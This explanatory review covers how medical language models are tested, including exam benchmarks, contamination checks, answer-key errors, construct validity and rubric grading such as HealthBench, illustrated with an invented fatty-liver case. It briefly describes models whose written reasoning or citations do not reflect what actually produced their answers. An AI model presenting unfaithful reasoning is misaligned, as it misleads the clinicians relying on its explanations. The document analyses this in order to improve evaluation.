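# Testing the Clinical Knowledge and Traceable Reasoning of Medical Language Models

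## What does it mean for a language model to know medicine and show its reasoning?

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. To answer a question, it picks a piece based on its prediction, adds it to the text, and predicts again from everything written so far. A medical language model is any large language model that people use for medical questions. *A systematic review of ethical considerations of large language models in healthcare* dates the start of broad medical experimentation with these models to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

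Some developers build models specifically for medicine by training a network on biomedical papers from the start, training a general model further on medical text, or tuning it on examples that experts have selected. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes these approaches in a survey of the field. Most of the evidence, however, concerns general systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) mapped 11,628 PubMed records and found that models built for biomedicine never exceeded 2.6% of model mentions in any quarter.

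Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model predicts the rest of its output from text that includes these steps, so writing them can change the answer, and it often helps with problems that have several stages. A doctor can also read the steps, but they may not describe what happened inside the network.

To diagnose a patient, a clinician starts from findings (what the patient reports and what the examination and tests show) and works back to a cause. The clinician keeps a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings, and reorders it as results arrive. Management means deciding which tests to order, what to prescribe, whom to refer and when to see the patient again. A doctor can manage a patient well while the diagnosis is still open, by ruling out the most dangerous possibility first, and a correct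 diagnosis does little good if the doctor then prescribes the wrong dose.

### An invented patient

In this invented case, a 60-year-old with type 2 diabetes and fat in the liver on ultrasound comes in for a routine review. Blood tests show an AST of 80 units per litre, an ALT of 64 units per litre and a platelet count of 150 billion per litre. AST and ALT are enzymes that leak from injured liver cells. Platelets are cell fragments that help blood clot, and their number tends to fall as the liver scars.

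The scarring, or fibrosis, is what the doctor should worry about, because it predicts death from liver disease far better than the fat does. A biopsy would show it directly, but fatty liver is much too common for doctors to biopsy everyone who has it. They start with an index called FIB-4, which needs only the patient's age and three routine blood results:

FIB-4 = (age × AST) / (platelets × √ALT) = (60 × 80) / (150 × 8) = 4,800 / 1,200 = 4.0

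*From Evidence to Implementation* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the usual reading of the index. The risk of advanced fibrosis is low below 1.3 and high above 2.67, and results from 1.3 to 2.67 are indeterminate. At 4.0, the invented patient is well into the high range, but this is not a diagnosis. An acute illness or a low platelet count with some other cause can distort the index, and many high scores in general practice are false alarms because few patients there have advanced fibrosis. The lower threshold rises to 2.0 for patients over 65, and the index is not very accurate for those under 35. The usual next step is a more specific test, either elastography (a scan that measures liver stiffness) or a blood test called ELF.

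This case requires several skills, and a model may have some without the others. It might recite the 2.67 threshold but be unable to apply it. It might correctly compute a FIB-4 of 4.0 when given the numbers and asked for the index, but fail to notice that the index is worth calculating when a doctor pastes in the results and asks only whether the diabetes tablets need changing. Citing the right guideline is a separate skill, because the document has to exist, support the advice, and cover a 60-year-old with fatty liver rather than, say, someone with hepatitis C.

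Benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, have mostly tested whether a model can do a medical calculation rather than whether it can work out which calculator to use. *MedCalc-Pro* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared six earlier benchmarks of medical calculation and found that five name the calculator in the question. Clinicians often state only a goal, such as assessing a patient's stroke risk. When the questions stated only a goal, one existing system that looks up formulas before calculating fell to zero on tasks where one score feeds into another, because it could not find a usable formula. It had been the strongest of the existing systems when the question named the calculator.

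*MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made the task harder still by giving 23 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 118 vaguely worded requests, a database of patient records to search, and tools for web search and calculation. Even the leading models had trouble selecting all the calculators a task required, and models tended to do the arithmetic themselves instead of running code. The question about diabetes tablets is a harder test than either benchmark because it doesn't indicate that somebody wants a risk assessment, as these requests still do.

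Doctors also miss possible liver disease. In *Low Rates of MASLD Screening in Young Adults With Type 2 Diabetes*, a study of 6,891 patients, 13% had a FIB-4 index of at least 1.3, but only 1.9% had both a recorded diagnosis of fatty liver disease and a follow-up scan or biopsy. FIB-4 works poorly in young adults, so these figures don't reliably measure how often doctors made mistakes. Still, the fair comparison for a model is ordinary practice, in which doctors miss a good deal.

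### Five claims

The claim that a model "knows medicine and can explain itself" may mean any of five things, and each needs its own kind of test.

| Claim | In the invented case | Tests that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: the model can produce a medical fact | It gives 2.67 as the upper threshold | Examination questions |
| Application: it fits the fact to a patient | It works out 4.0 and suggests a second test | Written cases, unfolding cases and real records, scored by clinicians or against a list of criteria |
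| Evidence traceability: a reader can follow its claims to a source that supports them and applies to the patient | The guideline passage exists, backs the advice and covers this patient | Audits of sources |
| Faithfulness: its stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer | The written calculation really led to the advice | Experiments that alter the reasoning or the question; inspection of the model's internals |
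| Benefit: people who use it are safer or better treated | More such patients get the right follow-up, and fewer come to harm | Trials with patients and clinicians; counts of harmful errors |

Success on one row implies little about the others. For example, a model's written reasoning can be correct but unfaithful. The model might advise further testing because diabetes and a lowish platelet count often precede that advice in its training text, and also write out a correct FIB-4 calculation that played no part in the answer. A doctor marking the answer would give it full credit. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, therefore call what a marker sees "expressed" reasoning. They argue that scoring the text cannot settle whether the reasoning caused the answer, because a response can be complete and correct even when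 the reasoning did not cause it. Settling that requires an intervention, such as deleting a step and checking whether the answer changes.

Traceability is easy to confuse with faithfulness, and it may be more useful to a working doctor, who can open the cited guideline and check the threshold without knowing anything about how the model works. But a sound citation is no evidence of how the model reached its advice, since the model could have added the source afterwards.

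How much a model benefits patients also depends on the people using it. Excellent advice doesn't help a patient whose doctor ignores it, and a confident mistake does the most damage when nobody checks it. Evidence on benefit is also the most limited. Of the 11,628 records that Bin Tareaf and colleagues mapped, 84 (0.7%) were randomised controlled trials.

Medical educators have made some of these distinctions for decades. In 1990 George Miller proposed a pyramid of clinical competence with four tiers: a trainee knows, knows how, shows how (in a simulation) and does (with real patients). Peng and colleagues adapt the pyramid to language models and build a benchmark with 1,000 samples at each of five levels. They match their top level, which includes conversations over several turns and discharge summaries, to Miller's "does". That seems generous, because Miller's top tier is performance in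 actual practice and a fixed set of samples is closer to "shows how" at best. The pyramid also doesn't cover faithfulness. Jiang and colleagues point out that educators' tools generally rely on the assumption that a trainee's account of their reasoning is meaningful. That assumption needs to be tested for language models.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or depression. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability or trait that its users say it measures. A depression questionnaire that asked mostly about sleep might give consistent scores but still measure depression poorly.

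Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, applied the idea to MedQA, a popular benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing examinations. They took the correct answer to each question, a drug or a diagnosis, and found ten notes in a hospital's records where that drug or diagnosis appeared in the doctor's assessment and plan. Then they tested the same models on both. Their main measure was a conditional probability:

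α = P(correct on the real case | correct on the matching MedQA question)

If the benchmark predicted real performance perfectly, α would be close to 1. For GPT-4 it was 0.29, while the model's overall accuracy on the real cases was 0.28, so knowing that it had answered an exam question correctly barely helped predict how it would do on matching patients. For Llama 3 the figures were 0.56 and 0.48, so its exam answers were slightly more predictive. GPT-4 scored higher than Llama 3 on MedQA (0.71 to 0.54) but lower on the hospital notes (0.28 to 0.48).

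There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, which lowers its score for reasons that may have little to do with knowledge. The matching is also rough, as Alaa and colleagues accept, because two patients who share a diagnosis can otherwise be very different. The models are old by now, but the method and the argument behind it will outlast them. Licensing examinations work tolerably well as proxies for human readiness because examiners have refined them over decades of watching human candidates. A person who passes has normally also spent years on wards, and a model with the same score is not guaranteed to have that person's other abilities.

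One remedy is to test models on real patient records, which researchers have seldom done. Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* cites a review that found only 5% of studies evaluating these models in health care used real patient data.

### Why there is often no single correct answer

Every test needs a reference answer, the answer or judgement that it treats as correct. This is easy to set for the arithmetic in the invented case, where 4.0 is right and 3.0 is wrong, but it is less clear what should be done about a result of 4.0.

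The European guidance *Steatotic liver disease trajectory* recommends that a FIB-4 of 1.3 or more be enough for referral to a liver specialist. In *MetALD in Clinical Practice*, a review of patients who have metabolic risk factors and also drink more than a little, a raised FIB-4 leads first to a second-line test, and referral is not automatic. The Japanese guideline by Akuta, Kogiso and colleagues (2026), *Evidence-based clinical practice guidelines for metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease (MASLD) 2026*, bases the first assessment on FIB-4 and the platelet count. The thresholds also differ. The British *Guidelines on the management of abnormal liver blood tests* from 2017 extend the indeterminate range to 3.25, so a patient at 3.0 would be indeterminate under those guidelines but high-risk under the usual threshold.

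Practising clinicians also differ. In the survey *Health care provider perspectives toward managing people living with obesity*, 78% of primary care doctors said they would refer a patient with a FIB-4 above 2.67, compared with 37% of gastroenterologists. Part of that gap exists because gastroenterologists are often the doctors who receive these referrals. But 68% of gastroenterologists would order a second fibrosis test, compared with roughly 40% of primary care doctors. If a benchmark's reference answer were "refer", many of these gastroenterologists would get it wrong, as would most of the primary care doctors if the answer were "order elastography".

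Later evidence sometimes shows whether a model's answer was right, but not always. The traditional reference test for fibrosis is a biopsy, which takes a tiny piece of the liver and can miss scarring elsewhere, as *Prediction Models Versus Fibrosis-4 Index (FIB-4) for Advanced Fibrosis* notes. A biopsy also shows only how scarred the liver is, and whether referral was the right decision depends on waiting times, cost and what the patient wants as well. Management often has more than one defensible plan, as Jiang and colleagues note, so a test of management needs either a range of acceptable answers or a good reason for insisting on one.

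### Why the studies trail the models

Developers replace their models every few months, and a randomised trial takes a year or two to get from design to publication, so some lag is unavoidable. Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured this lag as the time between the release of the newest model a study names and the study's publication. The average grew from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. The median was 21 months for randomised trials and three months for preprints, which are papers posted before peer review.

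Slow publishing is sometimes clearly the reason that studies report on outdated models. *Performance Evaluation and Implications of Large Language Models in Radiology Board Exams* appeared in January 2025 with results from late-2023 model versions, which its authors attribute to the wait between submission and publication. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute more of the delay to researchers' choice of model. In their data, 62% of randomised trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, the trials were no further behind than other types of study.

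That comparison rests on only 22 trials, and the way lag was measured makes it weaker than it looks. A study that names GPT-4 is treated as using the newest GPT-4 release available when it was published, so a slow trial of a model family that keeps receiving updates will look current whatever version it used. But a trial that began with the standard ChatGPT of 2023 and took two years is counted as having chosen a discontinued model. Both the choice of model and the delay before publication probably matter.

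*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. Besides using old models, researchers often test a smaller, cheaper version of the best model, or leave its reasoning mode and tools switched off. On a general index of capability, the median paper's model scored 10.45 points below the best one available at the time of testing. By comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap shrinks to 3.52 points among the 746 papers that give a test date and a model the index covers. Estimated test dates may explain part of the difference, or researchers who report more carefully may also test better models. Only 18.4% of the full papers state when the testing took place, and about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general from the particular model tested.

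A reader should first look for the exact model, its version, the date and the settings, because a label such as "GPT-4" can cover several versions that behave differently, as Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026) acknowledge in *Authors' Reply*. A poor result from an old model is weak evidence that a current one would fail, and no evidence that it would pass. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests and say they do not know which results would change. A good result usually carries over to newer models better than a poor one, although an update can make some behaviours worse. Findings about the tests themselves stay valid longest, because a benchmark that gives away the name of the calculator does so for every model that takes it.

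## What do examination questions show about a model's knowledge?

Researchers mostly test medical language models with examination questions. Alaa and colleagues found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on these models from the previous five years used public benchmarks built from medical exams, most often MedQA. Exam questions are easy to mark, because a program only has to compare the letter the model chose with the correct one, and they cover far more of medicine than a panel of doctors could grade by hand. They test recall most directly, although many describe a patient and so also require the model to apply some of what it knows.

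### Building the main collections

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a set of questions from the licensing examinations of the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, taken from real and mock papers publicly available online. The US part has 12,723 questions, of which 1,273 form the test set. A typical question has more than 100 words. In one example, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urinating since a trip on which he had unprotected sex. His urine contains white blood cells, but the culture grows nothing. The options are the organisms that cause chlamydia, tuberculosis and syphilis, plus lupus. Jin and colleagues deleted one wrong option at random from each US question, leaving four, to stay within fair use of copyrighted material. The score is the percentage of correct answers, so random guessing would get 25%.

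*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is larger and has much shorter questions. It contains 193,155 questions from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from mock tests. The questions average about 13 words, so many test only factual recall. The training set consists of the mock questions, and the test set consists of real exam questions going back to 1991. The best model Pal and colleagues tried scored 47%, compared with about 90% for the strongest human candidates.

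*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) tests reading more than recall. Its questions come from the titles of research papers, such as whether statins before bypass surgery reduce a heart rhythm disorder afterwards. The model reads the paper's abstract with the conclusion removed and has to answer yes, no or maybe. Two annotators, only one of whom saw the conclusions, labelled 1,000 of these questions and dropped any on which they could not agree. The reference answer is therefore roughly what the researchers concluded, and a model gets no credit for noticing that a conclusion goes beyond the evidence. A single human reader scored 78%, and answering "yes" every time would score 55%.

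*Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi et al., 2023) combined these three sets into a collection called MultiMedQA. It also included six medical and biological subjects from MMLU, a general exam benchmark with 57 subjects. Three more sets contain questions from the public: LiveQA, MedicationQA and HealthSearchQA, a new set of 3,173 common web searches. The multiple-choice parts are scored by the percentage of correct answers, while clinicians and lay readers rate a sample of the free-text answers. The MMLU parts are small (100 to 272 test questions each) and vary in relevance. For example, one "college medicine" question is about the main factors that determine success in sport.

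### Rising scores and saturation

In 2020, the best system that MedQA's creators tried scored 36.7% on the US questions. Singhal and colleagues reached 67.6% with Flan-PaLM, the general model from which they made the better-known Med-PaLM. Flan-PaLM wrote out 11 chains of thought per question and gave the most frequent answer, which added more than seven points. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* gives several of the scores that followed. Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, cite 96% for OpenAI's o1-preview, and *Medical reasoning in LLMs* reports a score for DeepSeek R1 on a sample of 100 questions.

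| Year of model | Model | MedQA score (US questions) | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Best of several text-retrieval systems | 36.7% | Jin and colleagues |
| 2022 | PubMedGPT, later BioMedLM | 50.3% | *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* |
| 2022 | Flan-PaLM | 67.6% | Singhal and colleagues |
| 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 | 86.5% | *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* |
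| 2023 | GPT-4 | above 90% | *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* |
| 2024 | o1-preview | 96% | Kim and Yoon |
| 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 93% (100 questions) | *Medical reasoning in LLMs* |

The rise in scores is real, but small differences in the table are weak evidence that one model is better than another. The table lists GPT-4 at above 90%, while Alaa and colleagues measured it at 71%. Differences in prompting probably explain most of that gap, which is wider than the gap between any two leading models. Ranking models requires scores from one team using one procedure.

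o1-preview scored 96% on MedQA, missing about 51 of its 1,273 questions, and chance alone could move that score by a point in either direction. A later model can gain at most four points. The test is saturated, meaning that leading models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. MedQA can still distinguish between small models, some of which score in the fifties. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, still includes MedQA and MedMCQA.

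Harder questions might separate the top models again, but one attempt found no statistically significant differences. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) had six leading models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, write extremely difficult board-style questions, judge one another's questions and take the resulting 300-question exam. They scored between 85.7% and 91.7%. This is weak evidence that the models are equally good, because an exam of this size could reliably detect only gaps of about nine points. The selection of questions probably narrowed the gaps too, because at least four of the six models had to accept a question and its answer as valid, which tends to remove questions on which models disagree.

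The models differed more in how well they wrote questions than in how well they answered them. The panel accepted 94.8% of the questions that GPT-5.1 wrote but only 46.0% of DeepSeek's. Five physicians answered 90 of the questions and got 85.6% right. The models got 94.4% under a generous rule that counted a question as correct if three of the six models answered it correctly. The difference between the physicians and the models was not significant.

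### Wrong and ambiguous answer keys

When a model misses only 4% of the questions, the quality of the answer key starts to matter. Singhal and colleagues print a MedQA question about a 65-year-old man with high blood pressure and an "end diastolic murmur", a noise late in the phase when the heart fills. According to the key, the cause is a stiff left ventricle. But a stiff ventricle typically produces an extra heart sound at that moment, not a murmur. A late diastolic murmur is a textbook sign of a narrowed mitral valve, and thickened mitral valve leaflets are among the options scored as wrong, so a good cardiologist could easily lose this mark.

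For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), the paper that introduced the Med-Gemini models, Google's researchers had US primary care physicians relabel every question in the US test set. The physicians flagged any question that lacked a figure or other necessary information, had the wrong answer marked as correct, or had more than one defensible answer.

Errors like these limit the score a model can reach by answering correctly. If 3% of the answers in the key were wrong, a doctor who answered every question correctly would score about 97%. A model that scored 99% would have to reproduce most of the key's mistakes, most likely because its training data included the answers.

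### Contamination

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, is a serious possibility for MedQA because its questions came from public websites. The direct way to detect it is to search the training data for the test questions, but most developers keep that data secret. Pal and colleagues removed from MedMCQA's test set any question that nearly duplicated another in the collection. This prevents leakage from MedMCQA's own training questions, but not contamination from web pages in a model's training data.

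Outsiders therefore look for signs of memorisation in a model's answers. In *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025) took questions that their models had answered correctly and shuffled the options. A model that had only memorised "the answer is C" should then fail. The five large models, including o1, mostly kept choosing the right answer, even when the list was padded to 26 options. The three small models were much less consistent, and Wen and colleagues infer that they rely heavily on memorised answers. But small models may also be inconsistent because they favour certain letters, and some of their original correct answers were presumably lucky guesses.

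*Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar check on ten models, mostly Chinese, in 2024. On knowledge questions, the models' answers stayed consistent 94% of the time when the answer options were reshuffled, but their accuracy was 86%, so some of the consistent answers were wrong. Shuffling also cannot detect a model that has memorised the words of the right answer instead of its letter.

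New or private questions are better evidence. Prem and colleagues checked their 300 questions against MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA, MMLU and official US sample questions for exact matches and shared runs of ten words, and found no duplicates. *Fine-grained evaluation of large language models in medicine* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a Chinese test bank that is not public, and o1 answered 2,548 of its 2,809 questions correctly (91%). Contamination may well add a few points to published MedQA scores, but it seems unlikely to account for most of the leading models' correct answers.

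A developer can also prepare a model for the exam without contamination. MedQA comes with 10,178 US training questions, and Google tuned Med-Gemini on worked reasoning for such questions. Such training is legitimate, but the resulting score partly reflects practice with the format.

### Cues in the answer options

A multiple-choice question lists four possible diagnoses, which a doctor seeing a patient would have to come up with unaided. In the question about the man with pain on urinating, lupus and tuberculosis are easy to rule out, and a model that would never have named chlamydia unprompted can still pick it from the list.

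Adding options makes the test harder, and guessing explains only part of the effect. Flan-PaLM's score fell from 67.6% with four options to 62.0% with five. If it knew the answer to a fraction k of the questions and guessed blindly on the rest, then

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.676, so k ≈ 0.57

and a fifth option should have lowered the score only to about 65%. The larger drop suggests that the model often found its answer by comparing the options, which gets harder with each one added. Alaa and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as the number of options rose, for every model they tested.

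In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) removed the cue altogether by replacing the correct option in 100 sampled MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". After a clinician checked whether the new option was correct in each question, 68 questions remained. Six models answered both versions of these in March and April 2025, writing out their reasoning each time.

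All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57 (a drop of 8.8 percentage points) and o3-mini from 65 to 54 (16.2 points). Llama 3.3 70B fell furthest, from 55 to 29 (38.2 points). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, although the article assigns these drops to the three models differently in its text and its table. Bedi and colleagues argue that the change should not affect a model that reasons through a case, and that the drops therefore point to pattern matching.

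A sceptic might reply that this conclusion goes too far, because replacing the correct answer with "none of the other answers" also changes what the question tests. Suppose an exam asked for the best next step for the invented patient with a FIB-4 of 4.0, and "none of the other answers" replaced "elastography". If a liver biopsy were still on the list, a candidate might reasonably choose it as the best remaining option. Rejecting every option is a different skill from choosing the best one. Exam writers also seldom make "none of the above" the right answer, so a model may have learned to avoid it, as students do. Nobody gave the altered questions to doctors, so we don't know how much their scores would drop. The sample is also small, and the 95% interval for DeepSeek R1's drop runs from 2.7 to 18.9 points.

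The two models trained to reason at length lost the least, which fits the idea that checking each option in turn helps. Wen and colleagues found the same weakness in all eight of their models. It was worse when "none of the above" was not a listed option and the prompt only told the model to say so if nothing fitted. Most models then correctly answered less than 40% of the questions they had previously got right. Whatever the cause, this failure to reject every option is a problem in a clinic, where a doctor may paste in a list of diagnoses that omits the right one. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so it is unclear how far the weakness persists in current ones.

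### Do exam scores predict other performance?

Even a clean exam score matters mainly for what it predicts. Kim and Yoon collected 702 results for 85 models from 168 studies they classed as clinical evaluations. They compared these results with the models' benchmark scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. MedQA had the highest correlation with the clinical results of any benchmark, at 0.59. Its average correlation with the other medical benchmarks was 0.81, so these exams correlate more strongly with one another than with the clinical results.

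The correlation of 0.59 probably overstates how closely exam scores track clinical performance. Two thirds of the "clinical" results were multiple-choice scores, and 16% came from board examinations. MedQA's correlation was noticeably weaker for communicating with patients, overall management and extracting information from records. Kim and Yoon also had to estimate 42% of the medical benchmark scores statistically because nobody had published them. However, the clinical tasks covered fewer than four models on average, and the noise from such small comparisons usually lowers a correlation.

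The clinical results also correlated with scores on non-medical tests, at 0.54 for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 0.52 for HumanEval, a programming test. A high MedQA score seems to reflect general capability about as much as medical knowledge.

Alaa and colleagues got a less encouraging result from real hospital notes, where GPT-4 and Llama 3 ranked in the opposite order. Across all seven models in their results, the rank correlation between scores on MedQA and on the notes is about zero. Leaving out GPT-4, which often gave no answer on the notes, raises it only to about 0.1. PMY MedLlama, a model tuned for medicine, had the top MedQA score (75%) but scored 36% on the notes. Seven models, most of them closely related, are too few for a firm conclusion, but the test's content could plausibly explain the mismatch. MedQA contains proportionally more questions about diagnosis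 and fewer about treatment than real notes do, and its vignettes leave out the irrelevant detail found in patient records.

### Splitting one total into areas of knowledge

Two models with the same total may know different things. Teachers have the same problem with students, and cognitive diagnostic modelling is one of their solutions. Zheng and colleagues applied it to 41 models. Experts had labelled each of the 2,809 questions in the Chinese test bank with the areas of medicine it requires, between one and three out of 22. If a model has either mastered an area or not, there are 2²² possible profiles, about 4.2 million. Each profile implies a pattern of right and wrong answers, and the method gives a model the profile whose pattern is closest to its real answers. In the simplest version the distance is

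d = Σ |yᵢ − ηᵢ|

where yᵢ is 1 if the model answered question i correctly, and ηᵢ is 1 if the profile includes every area that the question requires. Zheng and colleagues used a refined version that allows for partial mastery of a question's areas and weights the questions differently.

Three models with nearly equal totals mastered different sets of areas. GLM-4.1v-9B-Thinking had the highest total of the three (1,914) but mastered only two of the five areas on which they differed, while GLM-4-Air (1,901) and MedGemma-27B (1,890) mastered three each. Most of the 41 models mastered 20 of the 22 areas. None mastered liver disorders or the area that combines electrocardiograms, blood pressure and lipids.

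There are good reasons to doubt the finding about the liver. Only 15 questions cover liver disorders, and radiology and neuroscience have three each. The threshold for mastery also seems too low in cardiology, which every model mastered, including one with half a billion parameters that was among the worst overall. The weighting may be partly responsible. It multiplies each question by 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of models that got it right, and sets p to 0.0001 when all or none did. A question that half the models answer correctly has a weight of 4, while one that no model answers correctly has a weight of about 10,000. One question with a wrong answer in the key could therefore be enough to mark a whole area as unmastered by every model. A profile of knowledge by area would be useful to a hospital choosing a model for its liver clinic, but it needs many more questions per area.

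### Countries, languages and dates

Most published MedQA scores cover only the US questions, so they show familiarity with medicine as it is taught and examined in the US. High scores carry over to some other languages. In *Performance of DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT (GPT-o3-mini), and Gemini 2.0 Flash*, three chatbots scored between 93% and 96% on 200 German questions, while students averaged 35%. But German is well represented online, so this result is weak evidence of how chatbots would perform in languages that are not.

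Knowing a country's language is different from knowing its medical practice, because drug choices, common infections and referral rules vary between countries. MedMCQA might have tested knowledge of Indian practice, but Pal and colleagues removed every question containing the word "India", along with those containing words such as "map" and "graph", to keep only questions that a model could answer from the text alone. The remaining questions largely cover medicine that India shares with other countries.

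Answer keys also go out of date. MedMCQA's test set includes exam papers from the early 1990s, and a model that follows current guidance could lose marks on any question where treatment has changed since. The FIB-4 index has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the 2017 British guidelines and the usual threshold classify a result of 3.0 differently. A single accuracy figure cannot distinguish a model that can apply each rule in the right setting from one that has learned only the rule more common in its training text. Testing for this would require questions that name the country and the year, which these benchmarks seldom include.

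### What a near-perfect score supports

A low score on MedQA is more informative than a high one. If a current model failed half the questions, a hospital could reject it without further testing, because it would lack facts that any newly qualified doctor knows. A score of 96% supports only the claim that the model can access the tested content when a question supplies the relevant findings and lists the right answer among a few options.

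Nearly all current leading models would probably choose elastography for the invented patient if an exam question gave the liver results and asked for the next step. Their score on such questions gives little indication of whether they would mention the liver when the doctor asks only about diabetes tablets.

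## How are free-text medical answers scored?

The doctor who asks about the invented patient's diabetes tablets will get several paragraphs back. No program can check them against an answer key, because two good replies may have hardly a sentence in common. Older automatic metrics such as ROUGE-L measure how much wording a reply shares with a reference text, so a reply that copies the reference but gets the dose wrong still scores well. Many researchers now use a rubric instead, which is a list of weighted criteria for what an answer should and shouldn't do. Because doctors' time is expensive, another language model, called the model grader, usually marks the answers.

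### HealthBench

The best-known rubric benchmark is HealthBench, which Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025. It consists of 5,000 simulated health conversations, each ending with a message for the tested model to answer. Physicians wrote the criteria for judging the replies. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 262 physicians took part in the project. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for errors and unsafe advice, and belongs to one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following.

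*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied these rubrics to Google's AI-written search summaries. The median summary was scored on 12 criteria. About 30% of the criteria described something to avoid. 85% were specific to one conversation, and the rest came from a set of 34 "consensus" criteria that recur across conversations.

The original grader is GPT-4.1. It receives the conversation, the reply and a single criterion, and returns only whether the reply meets that criterion, so a rubric with 12 criteria takes 12 separate requests. A program then computes the score, using a formula that Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, also adopt:

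score = (points of all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points)

Suppose the rubric for the invented patient has four criteria. A reply gets +10 for pointing out possible liver scarring and recommending a second test, +7 for asking about alcohol, +5 for answering the question about the tablets, and −8 for announcing that the patient has cirrhosis. The model answers the question and recommends elastography, but it also announces cirrhosis and never mentions alcohol:

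(10 + 5 − 8) / (10 + 7 + 5) = 7/22 ≈ 0.32

The denominator excludes negative points, so a perfect reply scores 1, and a reply that only gave the false diagnosis of cirrhosis would score −8/22, or −0.36. A model's overall score is its average over all conversations, limited to the range from 0 to 1. Points gained can offset points lost. If the model also asked about alcohol, its score would double to 0.64 despite the false diagnosis, which is why some later rubrics give dangerous errors special weight.

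Some of HealthBench's criteria contain mistakes. Hisada and colleagues had physicians adapt 79 of the conversations and their rubrics for Japan. More than a third of the problems they fixed during quality control came from the original rubrics. One rubric deducted 8 points for first-aid instructions that a good reply should include. Another both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping the same medication. No reply can get full marks on a contradictory rubric, so the highest achievable score on HealthBench is somewhat below 1.

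Rubrics also reflect the medical system of the country where they were written. In one conversation about chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly told a user in Japan to call 119 for an ambulance. The reply scored 0.51 under a plain translation of the rubric, which required the Brazilian emergency numbers, and 0.84 under a version that physicians had adapted. None of the 54 replies from 18 models met the translated emergency-call criterion, but 48 met the adapted one. The ranking of the models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.82) because a bad criterion tends to lower every model's score by the same amount, so a ranking can look stable even when many of the individual verdicts are wrong.

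### Scores since 2025

In the original results, GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored replies written by physicians by April 2025, without physicians editing the models' replies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Physicians could improve replies from September 2024 models by editing them. OpenAI cautioned that doctors do not normally write chat replies to medical questions, so the comparison is weak evidence about who would give better care.

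Arora and colleagues also measured reliability by sampling several replies to each conversation and averaging the worst scores. A small failure rate matters a great deal under this measure. If a model gives a poor reply to some question 5% of the time, the chance of at least one poor reply in 16 attempts is

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56

Each patient sees only one of those replies, but a chatbot with millions of users will constantly give some of them the poor one. The measure probably overstates the problem somewhat, because the grader's mistakes can also lower the worst score. When Hisada and colleagues had the same replies graded twice against identical criteria, 7.3% of the verdicts changed.

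OpenAI's later test, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases built around questions that clinicians ask in their work, as *InclusionMed* (2026) describes. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores from spring 2026, on a scale up to 100:

| Who or what answered | Score |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Clinicians (GPT-5.4 in a workspace for doctors) | 59.0 |
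| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

Putting GPT-5.4 in the clinicians' workspace added 11 points, while upgrading from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 added only two. A hospital that buys access to the model without the workspace may not get the performance it expects from the top score.

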